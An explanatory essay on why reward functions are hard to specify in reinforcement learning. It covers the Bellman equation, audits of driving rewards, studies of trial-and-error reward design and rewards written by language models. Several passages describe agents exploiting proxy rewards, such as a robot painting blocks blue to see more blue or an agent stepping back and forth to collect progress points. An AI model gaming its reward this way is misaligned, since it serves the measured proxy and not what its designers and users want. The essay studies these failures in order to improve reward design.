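# Why reward functions are hard to specify in reinforcement learning, and how recursive definitions of value try to get around it

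## Reward, return and value: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, without being shown the correct action. After each step it receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time. Engineers have used the method to play board games and video games, control robots and manage communication networks, and since about 2022 it has played a large part in training language models on human judgements. Its mathematics goes back to Richard Bellman's dynamic programming of the 1950s. Much of the modern field rests on the work of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who received the 2024 Turing Award for it, as Bista notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

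Deciding what to reward is hard. Rewards arrive step by step, but people usually care about where the steps lead. A designer who tries to score each step by its eventual consequences has to forecast those consequences, weigh one good against another, find something measurable to stand for each good, and specify the result for every situation the program might meet. Recursive definitions of value, which express the worth of a situation through the worth of the situations that follow it, can relieve the designer of the forecasting but not of the other tasks.

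### States, actions and rewards

The agent is the learner and decision-maker, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in the next state. The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the transition probabilities and a reward function. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward function gives a number for each step, depending on the state, the action or the resulting state. In some papers, such as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), it depends on the state alone.

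Sutton and Barto's textbook gives a small example in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. A robot collects empty cans in an office. It has two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can. Searching with a high battery leaves the battery high with some fixed probability and low otherwise. Searching with a low battery may drain it completely, in which case someone has to rescue the robot and it gets a reward of −3. The battery level itself carries no reward, so a low battery is bad only because it can lead to lower rewards later.

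"Markov" means that the state must contain everything from the past that is relevant to the future. The position of a ball in flight is not enough, because a ball at that position could be moving at many speeds and in many directions. Position and velocity together come much closer. For the robot, the condition means assuming that the battery's next charge level depends on its current level and the chosen action, not on how it reached that level.

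The textbook also treats the reward calculation as part of the environment, even when it happens inside the robot's casing. The reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will.

### Policy, return and value

A policy, written π, is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly at random. The agent's aim is a policy that brings a high return, which is the sum of rewards over a whole course of events:

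G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward and r₂ is the one after it. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. When γ = 1, the return is a plain sum, which works as long as the sequence of rewards ends.

Nobody knows the return until the events are over, and the agent has to choose before then. It therefore works with expected returns, which the value functions V and Q define:

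V^π(s) = the expected return from state s when the agent follows π

Q^π(s, a) = the expected return from state s when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards

Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

The advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than what the policy would do on average. Since V is the average of Q over the policy's own choices, the advantages of those choices average to zero. Under an optimal policy, no action has a positive advantage, because taking it would improve a policy that is already optimal. The best action has an advantage of zero, and any worse action has a negative advantage whose size is the expected return lost by choosing it.

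Reward and value are easy to confuse because ordinary speech uses "good" for both. The designer specifies the reward, while value depends on the reward, the transitions and the policy, and the agent has to compute or estimate it. The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, calls rewards primary and values secondary because values are only predictions of reward. But the agent should choose actions by value, since the action with the highest immediate reward may lead to low-value states.

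*Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates the difference between reward and value with a grid of 25 squares. An agent moves at random, with γ at 0.9, and loses 1 whenever it bumps into the edge. Leaving square A earns a reward of 10 but puts the agent near the edge, where it is likely to bump. Leaving square B earns 5 and puts the agent in a better position. The value of A is 8.8, less than its reward, while the value of B is 5.3, slightly more than its reward. Both values are calculated from the two rewards, the penalty for bumping and the layout of the grid, rather than specified directly.

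Bista gives a more practical example, a drone that provides network coverage. Hovering over a dense crowd of users earns a high immediate reward, but the battery is low, and if the drone stays it may lose power and fail its mission. Flying off to recharge earns less now but may well bring a higher return.

### A machine that wears out

The same conflict arises in a problem with only two states. A machine is either good or worn. While it is good, its operator can run it hard or service it.

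| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | 10 | Worn |
| Good | Service | 6 | Good |
| Worn | Any | 2 | Worn, for ever |

Running the machine gives a larger immediate reward than servicing it, so an agent that compared only immediate rewards would run it. But running leads to smaller rewards later. An agent that always runs the machine receives 10 on the first step and 2 on every later step, while one that always services it receives 6 on every step. Both have received 12 after two steps, but after ten steps the totals are 28 for running and 60 for servicing. So over ten undiscounted steps, under the policy that always services, V(good) is 60, Q(good, run) is 28, and the advantage of running is −32.

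The designer can make the agent take account of wear by subtracting a penalty c whenever it runs the machine, so that running gives a reward of 10 − c. If c is more than 4, even an agent that considers only the next reward will choose to service. A rough guess at c is enough in a problem this small, but the guess stands in for a forecast of how much reward will be lost to wear. A worn machine earns 4 less at each later step than one that is serviced every time, so wear reduces the total reward by 36 if nine more steps remain and by 4 if only one does. The loss would also change if a mechanic found a way to restore worn machines. The designer has to work out these effects in advance and recalculate c whenever the facts change.

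The other way is to leave the rewards at 10, 6 and 2, which is what each step actually earns, and let the agent calculate how much wear will reduce later earnings. The agent can do this with the Bellman equation, and servicing will have the higher value if the agent gives future rewards enough weight. This method also has a drawback, because the agent must know or learn from experience that running leads to wear and that wear leads to low earnings, whereas with a penalty it gets this information immediately.

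The two methods can lead to different choices when circumstances change. Suppose the owner will scrap the machine after the present step, and the state records this. Wear no longer reduces future earnings, so an agent that computes consequences runs the machine and earns 10. An agent that looks only at the next reward, with a fixed penalty of 5 for wear, compares 5 for running with 6 for servicing, and services the machine even though it is about to be scrapped. An agent that looks ahead but also subtracts the penalty makes the same mistake, and on ordinary days it counts wear twice, once as the penalty and once as lower later earnings.

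A penalty for wear does belong in the reward if the owner minds the wear for its own sake, as the owner of a museum piece might. Marklund and colleagues call things wanted for themselves terminal goals, and things wanted because they lead to something else instrumental goals. For an ordinary factory owner, a machine in good condition is an instrumental goal.

### Winning at chess, and points for pieces

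Chess players already use both kinds of number. In Sutton and Barto's account, the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. Beginners also learn a list of points: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or a bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises against using this list to reward the agent for each capture, because the agent might find a way to take pieces even if it loses the game. As Van Roy remarks in the lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025), a player cares about protecting the queen only because it helps to win.

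The points assigned to chess pieces are better understood as rough estimates of value. Good evidence for this comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) took positions from its games and fitted a simple formula that predicted the result using only the difference in the number of each kind of piece. With the pawn set at 1, the fitted weights came close to the points beginners learn. The study then trained AlphaZero afresh on variants of chess and repeated the exercise for each.

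| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns may advance two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may also move sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

In the last two variants a player still wins by checkmate, so the reward is unchanged. Only the consequences of having a given piece have changed, yet the weights are very different. A designer who had written the old 9 points for a queen into the reward would now overvalue the piece by about a quarter where pawns may always advance two squares, and by about half where they may move sideways. The stalemate variant does change what counts as winning, but it shifts the weights much less. The study warns against treating the figures as a gold standard, since AlphaZero's games do not cover the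 variety of human play, but the differences between the variants are too large for that to matter much here.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) fitted piece weights in a similar way, but to the program's learned value function instead of to game results. They repeated the fit at successive stages of training and found that the weights settled near the conventional ones after 128,000 training steps. Piece counts became useful predictors of the program's evaluation early in training, and subtler factors such as king safety became useful later. The fit shows that something close to the familiar list of piece values can emerge in a system that nobody rewarded for captures, although it cannot show that the network literally counts pieces.

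Even under ordinary rules, the list of piece values is only an average. *PAWN* (2026) estimated each piece's worth by removing it and measuring the change in the evaluation given by Stockfish, a strong chess engine. A rook came out at only 3.77 pawns and a queen at 5.14. The paper suggests that this is because recent versions of Stockfish tie their evaluations to the chances of a win, a draw or a loss. Once a player is down a knight or a bishop, further losses change the expected result less and less. If that is right, how much a queen contributes to winning depends on how far the game is already decided.

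A designer can still use the list. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* recommends putting such prior knowledge into the initial policy or the initial value function, where it gives the agent a sensible start and experience can correct it. If the knowledge were in the reward, experience would not change it, and the agent would keep collecting points for queens no matter how many games it lost as a result.

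The true reward, r, is the reward function that would express what the designer wants. The proxy reward, r̂, is the one the designer actually writes or a program learns from people. In chess, the reward for winning is r itself, and a reward for capturing pieces would be an r̂. Van Roy considers chess one of the very limited domains in which a designer can often write r accurately. In more complex domains, he considers this difficult and perhaps impossible, partly because there may be infinitely many states to score.

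## Why a reward for long-run outcomes is hard to write

Chess players agree on what counts as winning and can see from the board who has won, but driving has no such score. A good drive gets people where they are going soon and comfortably, without hitting anyone or breaking the law, and much of this becomes clear only when the trip ends. Researchers have still written many reward functions for self-driving cars, and a few have gone back to check what those functions actually reward.

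### Four tasks in one number

Forecasting, weighing, measuring and spelling out all come up in a reward for driving.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a published reward that subtracts points whenever the car changes lanes. Like the penalty for wearing out a machine, this one is based on a forecast that changing lanes tends to end badly. That forecast is wrong when a pedestrian is behaving erratically at the roadside and the next lane is the safest.

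Even if designers could forecast every outcome perfectly, they would still have to decide how much each one matters. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress, travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on people outside the car. The designer has to combine these into a single number, and passengers, manufacturers, regulators and cyclists may disagree about how. For example, a designer who knows how many minutes a cautious route adds and how many injuries it prevents still has to decide how much delay to accept to prevent one injury.

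The difference between weighing and forecasting matters once an agent makes trade-offs. If the designer values both fuel and safety for their own sake and has weighted them correctly, an agent that gives up a little of one for more of the other is doing what the designer wants. But if the reward includes lane-keeping points only because lane-keeping predicts safety, an agent that gives up safety for more points is working against the designer's goal.

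To measure each good, the designer needs something observable to stand for it. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report miles per disengagement, the distance driven between times when the autonomous mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues note that this figure doesn't account for how difficult the roads were or how serious the averted accidents would have been. A nervous safety driver who takes over often may prevent collisions and still make the figure worse. If the designer leaves a good out altogether, changes in it don't affect the reward. A car with no measure of passenger comfort in its reward can earn more reward by accelerating and braking hard.

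A reward function has to give a number for every situation, including the ones nobody thought of. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, describe a designer who makes sure that the reward produces the right behaviour in the training scenarios they have in mind. The same reward may lead the agent astray when it later meets a new type of terrain. They propose that the agent should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of those training scenarios. Driving also presents many new situations. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points to differences in region, weather and driving environment, and Knox and colleagues add that local values and driving cultures differ too, so an ideal design might need many reward functions.

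Recursive definitions of value spare the designer only the forecasting. Given scores for arrivals, injuries and delays, an agent can work out how bad a lane change is, but it cannot determine how to weigh delay against injury, whether a sensor reading really corresponds to an injury, or how to correct a score that the designer set with different roads in mind.

### When a reward is aligned

Whether a designer has done these jobs well depends on what people would choose. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calls a reward function perfectly aligned if it puts outcomes, and lotteries over outcomes, in the same order as the human stakeholder does. A lottery here is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, state formally how a reward produces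 such an order. Let A and B be two probability distributions over trajectories, which are whole courses of states and actions, and let both begin from the same starting conditions. Then

A ranks at least as high as B exactly when E_A[G] ≥ E_B[G]

where G is the return and E the expected value. The reward is aligned when this order matches the stakeholders' own.

Knox illustrates the definition with three outcomes for a car. A successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0, and a crash has a return of −50. People would put the three in the same order. Now take a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash:

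0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

An agent that maximises expected return will set off, since 4 is more than 0. Most people would not drive if one trip in ten ended in a crash, so the reward is misaligned even though it ranks outcomes correctly when they are certain.

By choosing the size of the crash penalty, the designer therefore decides how much risk of a crash to accept. With these numbers, driving has the higher expected return as long as the chance of a crash is below one in six. A designer who wanted the limit to be one in a million would have to give a crash a return of about −10 million. Knox also warns about clipping, which caps the size of rewards and would remove most of a penalty that large.

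A reward is easier to check when its return has a plain meaning. Knox gives the example of a grid in which an agent should reach a goal as quickly as possible. If the agent receives −1 for every step until it arrives, the return is the travel time with a minus sign. If it instead receives +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for other steps, the return counts approaching steps, and the agent can collect more of them by stepping back and forth than by arriving. A third version gives −1 for each step that does not approach the goal. It produces the right behaviour only while the designer's own forecast of which steps lead to the goal is correct, and it goes wrong if somebody moves the goal.

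Muslimani and colleagues turned the definition into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks pairs of trajectories or lotteries, and the score compares that ranking with the one the reward produces:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The score is 1 when the rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

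Knox's example has four things to rank, counting the gamble, which makes six pairs. If a person prefers staying parked to the gamble, the reward's ranking matches theirs on five pairs and differs on one, for a score of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. That is fairly high for a reward that favours driving with a one in ten chance of a crash, because the coefficient counts every mismatched pair equally, however serious the mismatch. The score can still help designers choose a reward function. When Muslimani and colleagues gave it to 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, the participants' success rate at choosing reward functions that led to good behaviour rose by 41%.

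### The audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues applied checks of this kind to published driving rewards. They gathered every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at the top robotics and machine-learning venues when their survey began, and added some from respected driving venues, for a total of 19. They arbitrarily chose ten of these for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a drive, so Knox and colleagues wrote to the other research teams for the missing details.

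One check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking place. Any sensible group of stakeholders would choose the parked car. Knox and colleagues could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and in seven of those nine the car that crashed had the higher return.

Such a result arises because many reward functions give points for progress at every step, so a crash penalty has to outweigh all the points the car has collected before crashing. Knox's slides include a 2019 highway reward by Min and colleagues that gives up to 1 point per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so ten steps at full speed are enough to offset a crash.

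The two rewards that passed the crash-versus-parked test failed a finer check. For every reward, Knox and colleagues calculated the risk of crashing at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return, and converted it into kilometres per collision. One of the two, by Isele and colleagues, gives 1 for crossing an intersection, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step. Ignoring the small penalty per step, crossing has a higher expected return than staying parked as long as the car crashes in fewer than one crossing in eleven.

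For comparison, the researchers estimated how far various groups of Americans drive per collision. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even the strictest would favour putting a car on the road if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimated those drivers do. That estimate is rough, because they multiplied the age group's collision rate by 37 to allow for alcohol, and one of the nine rewards was written for a racing video game rather than for real roads, but neither caveat comes close to explaining a 2,000-fold difference.

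One practical argument for small crash penalties is that an agent that is still learning crashes a lot, so with a realistic penalty it may correctly conclude that it should never move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they treat it as a training problem that should not change the definition of the task. A designer could begin with a reasonably good policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true weight as the driving improves. Both approaches require the designer to specify the true weight first.

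The papers mostly skipped that step. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 used reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress to speed up learning, and that two more arguably did. The shaped rewards encouraged cars to stay near the middle of the lane, overtake, keep their distance or steer straight. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers chosen for close study. None of these eight explicitly separated the shaping from the true reward, and only two acknowledged that they used shaping. One of the two, by Jaritz and colleagues, also reported that their racing car missed the best line because its reward encouraged it to keep to the centre of the track.

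### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent on it, watched what the agent did, changed the weights or the terms, and repeated this until the behaviour looked right. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 reinforcement-learning experts about their most recent reward function, and 92% had used trial and error.

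The method does catch gross mistakes. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and they suspect the designers would have noticed any and adjusted the weights. But a designer who tunes a reward by watching one learning program may produce a reward that suits only that program.

Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water is in another, and walls block some of the paths between them. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. A reward function in this world assigns four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

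The researchers trained agents on 5,196 of these reward functions and ranked the functions by the true score they led to. Then they changed one setting of the learning program and ranked the functions again. The two rankings were nearly unrelated. The rank correlation was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each experience shifts the agent's estimates, gave a correlation of 0.11. With 107 rewards that human experts had written, the correlations between pairs of four different algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One of these rewards led to a total true score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another.

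With a discount factor of 0.99, the best reward was −0.05 whenever the agent was hungry and 0.5 whenever it was not, regardless of thirst. Since every episode has the same length, this reward ranks behaviour just as the true score does, and the agent learned for itself to fetch water. With a discount factor of 0.5, which gives the future little weight, the best reward had to be higher when the agent was not thirsty.

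Booth and colleagues then gave the same problem to 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. All the available algorithms could learn from the true score alone, yet 97% of the participants shaped their rewards. The rewards made the right behaviour optimal in 83% of cases when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but in only 47% when they were in opposite corners. The participants knew that their rewards had to work for every layout, so many of them understood the goal but failed to write a reward that captured it, even in a world of only 16 or 36 squares.

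Trial and error also led people to abandon better rewards they had already found. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

The researchers also recorded what participants said as they worked. Most (83%) set the rewards by asking how good it was to be in each state. One participant reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and worse to be thirsty than hungry, and so chose rewards of 1 for neither, −1 for both, 0.3 for hunger alone and −0.35 for thirst alone. These rewards rank the states sensibly, but an agent adds up its rewards, so the optimal policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 a step without risking the trip to the food. Only about 30% of the participants mentioned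 that rewards accumulate. Booth and colleagues consider this failure to consider accumulation the main reason so many rewards were invalid.

How well off the agent is in a state is closer to a value than to a reward, so these participants were specifying by hand a quantity that the agent would compute itself. They could have avoided this by scoring hunger alone. That approach suits Hungry Thirsty unusually well, because only one thing matters in the task, the agent can observe it perfectly, and everybody knows the true score.

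### Rewards written by language models

Designers can now ask a language model to write the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested how well this works in three simulated domains with several objectives each: setting lockdown rules during a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling a fleet of self-driving cars on a highway. Each domain had two different true rewards. The researchers measured alignment with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, comparing how the true reward and the language model's reward ranked 500 trajectories.

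In the direct method, the language model, Gemini 3, read a description of the task and wrote a reward function as a program. Some descriptions were ones a careful person might write. Others were more detailed than any person is likely to write, because a separate language model wrote them with access to the true reward's code.

The researchers compared this with their own method, EARS, which has two stages. In the first, one copy of the language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and they agree on a few measurable features, such as the share of the population in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. In the second, the program invents pairs of outcomes, each described only by its totals on those features. For example, one outcome might be a long, strict lockdown with few critical cases, and the other a looser lockdown with more. A judge picks the better outcome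 in each pair, and the program fits weights for the features to those choices. The judge doesn't have to predict what a lockdown will do, because the descriptions already include the consequences. That prediction is left to the agent that later learns from the reward.

With Gemini 3 as the judge, reading the same descriptions, the scores for four of the six true rewards were as follows.

| True reward | Realistic description, written directly | Realistic description, learned from preferences | Detailed description, written directly | Detailed description, learned from preferences |
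|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin: health risks | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: cost of treatment and risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Pandemic: critical cases, strictness and policy changes | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Traffic: average speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

A detailed description let the model write the reward perfectly when the true reward was a single quantity that the program could read off, the average speed of the traffic. The insulin reward for health risks instead balances a nonlinear measure of glucose risk against the dose. On this reward, the model scored 0.16 with no description of the goals and 0.21 with the most detailed one, a difference well within the noise of three runs. Learning from preferences raised the score to 0.84 with the same model and text. The description therefore held enough information to do much better, but the model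 used it poorly when it had to write the formula in one attempt.

The remaining two rewards were harder for both methods. One is a traffic reward that combines speed with safe distances and gentle acceleration. With the detailed description, direct writing scored 0.17 on it and preference learning scored 0.20, and with the realistic description direct writing did better. The other is a pandemic reward that adds a political cost for tightening the rules while infections are low. With the detailed description, learning from the language model's preferences scored 0.32. When the researchers instead used 2,000 noisy preferences generated from the true reward, the score reached 0.73, which suggests that the language model's judgments were a large part of the problem.

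The choice of features mattered at least as much as the preference judgments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also ran the second stage on the simulator's raw variables instead of the features from the first stage. Even when the preferences came from the true reward, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.44 for one insulin reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 for the other.

No people judged outcomes in these experiments, and the researchers leave open whether people could understand invented outcomes, some of which are physically impossible. They also did not train agents on the new rewards, because training in these domains takes a lot of compute. The 500 test trajectories came from agents learning from the true reward. An agent that optimised one of the new rewards might produce quite different trajectories, which the scores do not cover.

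### Rewards that depend only on observations

All the rewards so far can be computed only if the relevant facts are available. A simulator's state includes the number of critically ill patients, but a robot has only its sensor readings. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the 2019 post *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* that this limitation may make the designer's job impossible.

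Turner imagines a reward function that gives each image from the agent's camera the score that a wise and moral person would give it after long thought. Even this score can't be right in every case if it is based only on the image, because many different situations produce the same image. A black image could mean that all is well in a dark room or that something terrible is happening while the lens is covered. A picture of people dying could be real or a perfect fake.

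A summary in the discussion below the post gives a more everyday example. Someone wants a robot to gather all the blue blocks in a room, and rewards it for having blue in view. This may work well if the robot can only pick up and move blocks. If it also has a brush and blue paint, it can earn more reward by painting. The reward function is the same in both cases, so the designer can tell whether it is a good one only by working out everything the robot might do. When a reward measures the goal poorly, the designer therefore has to do the forecasting that was meant to be left to the agent. The agent will still compute the consequences of its actions, but only for how many blue pixels it sees.

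The post limits Turner's argument to a farsighted agent that finds the best policy, cannot see the whole world, and gets a reward that depends only on its current observation or the last few. If the agent can observe the full state, and the world is finite and deterministic, some reward function makes the desired policy the only optimal one. The argument also does not cover methods in which people judge whole trajectories.

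One commenter suggested scoring the agent's internal model of the world instead of its camera images. The agent would then gain nothing by painting a red block blue, provided its model still distinguished that block from one that was blue to begin with. Turner doubted that a learned model would make such distinctions reliably enough to stop an agent searching for the best score from exploiting its errors. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* notes that people pursue things they never see. A woman in Dominica who gives money to prevent malaria in Africa will probably never observe the life she saves. The post shows that an agent could use the expected value of such a hidden reward, given its beliefs, as the reward it perceives. The agent then doesn't need to observe the good directly, but somebody still has to define the hidden reward and give the agent beliefs that connect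 that reward to what it sees.

Turner has since withdrawn the framing of the 2019 post, though for a different reason. He now thinks it is a mistake to treat reward functions as specifying goals. In his view, a reward during training strengthens whatever computations led to it, much as a learning rate sets the size of an update, and the trained system need not end up pursuing reward. Others disagree, including the writer Gwern, cited in the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, who maintains that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do optimise reward.

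The dispute is about what a trained network comes to pursue. The 2019 argument was about optimal policies. The robot with the paint is still as much of a problem if an agent does compute the best policy for its reward.

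## The Bellman equation: defining value by the value of what comes next

The owner of the machine that wears out can say what each step earns: 10 for running a good machine, 6 for servicing it, and 2 once it is worn. The long-run cost of wear is harder to estimate. The Bellman equation lets a program calculate that cost from the earnings by relating the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it.

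### Splitting off the first reward

The equation is a rearrangement of the return. Every reward after the first carries at least one factor of γ, which can move outside a bracket:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

G = r₁ + γ(r₂ + γr₃ + γ²r₄ + …)

The bracket is itself a return, the one an agent would collect if it started in the next state. Its expected size is therefore the next state's value. If s′ stands for the next state, and E for the average over chance and over the policy's own choices, then

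V^π(s) = E[r₁ + γV^π(s′)]

This is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy π. It relies on the Markov condition, because V^π(s′) can represent the expected return from s′ onward only if that return doesn't depend on how the agent reached s′.

An agent looking for the best policy needs a version without π, which assumes the best action now and the best play afterwards:

V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

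V* is the value under an optimal policy, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The expression in square brackets is Q*(s, a), so an optimal agent picks the action with the highest Q*.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, works through a small case that involves chance. A manager can keep or replace a bus engine. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1 and has a 50% chance of leaving it with high mileage. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2, and replacing an engine costs 0.5 and brings back low mileage. With γ at 0.9, the optimal values are about 5.34 for low mileage and 4.31 for high, and the low-mileage figure satisfies the equation:

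1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 5.34 + 0.5 × 4.31) ≈ 5.34

At high mileage, keeping the engine has a Q* of 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.31, or about 4.08. Replacing it has a Q* of about 4.31, so the manager should replace the engine, even though doing so gives 0.7 less reward in the current period.

### The principle of optimality

Richard Bellman developed this approach as a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) derived his equations from what he called the principle of optimality. Under this principle, however an optimal plan begins, the rest of it must be the best plan for the resulting situation. Otherwise, the planner could improve the whole plan by swapping in a better continuation.

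The older approach was to list every possible sequence of decisions, compute the return of each and take the largest. Bellman pointed out that this requires far more information than anyone needs, because a planner who has a rule for what to do in each state, called a policy, doesn't need to know the later decisions in advance. Listing every policy is also infeasible for problems of moderate size, since 50 states with 50 actions each allow about 10⁸⁵ policies, by Rawat's figures. The Bellman equation avoids the list by comparing only the actions available in one state at a time.

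A year later, Bellman (1955) applied the principle to ageing factory equipment in *Notes in the Theory of Dynamic Programming*. In each period the owner keeps the machine or trades it in for a new one. Keeping it is worth the period's output minus upkeep, plus the discounted value of a machine one period older. Trading it in is worth the trade-in price minus the cost of a new machine, plus the new machine's output minus its upkeep, plus the discounted value of a one-period-old machine. The owner supplies prices, output and upkeep, and no term penalises age directly.

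The best policy is to keep a new machine until some age T and then replace it. Bellman noted that an owner who inherits a machine older than T should not always replace it at once. Depending on how output, upkeep and trade-in prices change with age, it may be more profitable to keep the old machine until a second critical age. A designer who turned "replace at T" into a penalty on every machine older than T would get those cases wrong.

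Simple scores sometimes give the right long-run answer. In another of Bellman's problems, a miner has two gold mines and one delicate machine, and each dig either extracts a fixed share of the gold left in the chosen mine or breaks the machine for good. The best rule is to dig in the mine with the higher ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss. But Bellman also cited a counterexample by Karlin and Shapiro showing that this rule fails in more complicated problems.

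### Solving the machine example

The Bellman equation can determine V even though V appears on both sides, just as x = 6 + 0.9x is true only when x = 60. That is the equation for the value of a machine that the operator services at every step. For a worn machine, the equation is x = 2 + 0.9x, so its value is 20.

The maximum complicates the algebra because we don't know beforehand which action gives the highest value. Value iteration avoids this problem by starting with a guess for every state, putting the guesses into the right-hand side of the equation, and using the results as the next guesses. Each round is called a sweep. With γ at 0.9 and both initial guesses at zero, the guesses in the machine example change as follows.

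| Sweep | Good: run | Good: service | V(good) | V(worn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 15 | 15 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 13.42 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 5.42 |
| 10 | 21.03 | 40.63 | 40.63 | 13.03 |
| 50 | 27.90 | 59.71 | 59.71 | 19.90 |
| Limit | 28 | 60 | 60 | 20 |

The first sweep counts only the immediate reward, so running beats servicing by 10 to 6. On the second sweep, running gives 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8 and servicing gives 6 + 0.9 × 10 = 15. Servicing stays ahead from then on. The values converge to 28 for running the machine first and 60 for servicing it every time. These equal the totals for ten undiscounted steps, because the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10.

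The early sweeps also give correct values for shorter problems. *CertRL* (2020) describes the result of n rounds of the fixed-policy calculation, starting from zero, as the value of an n-step process. Taking the maximum over actions in each round instead gives the best return for n steps. So the 10 on the first sweep is correct for an owner who will scrap the machine after one more step. With two steps left, the owner should service the machine once and then run it, for 6 + 0.9 × 10 = 15.

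The designer never had to price wear. The price comes out of the values, as the discounted difference between a good machine and a worn one:

0.9 × (60 − 20) = 36

Running earns only 4 more than servicing on the current step, which does not make up for the 36 in discounted future value lost to wear. Now suppose a mechanic learns to restore worn machines in one step, while they still earn their usual 2. The designer changes one transition, from worn to good, and leaves the rewards alone. The values become about 62.1 for good and 57.9 for worn, and the discounted loss from wear falls to about 3.8, so running is now slightly better. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the general rule that the reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how.

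### Why repeated updating reaches one answer

Starting from zero was convenient, but a worse guess would also have worked. Suppose the initial guesses are 0 for a good machine and 1,000 for a worn one. One sweep changes them to 910 and 902, and a second changes them to 825 and 813.8. From zero, the same two sweeps give 10 and 2, then 15 and 3.8. The largest gap between the two sets of guesses falls from 1,000 to 900 to 810, because each sweep multiplies it by γ.

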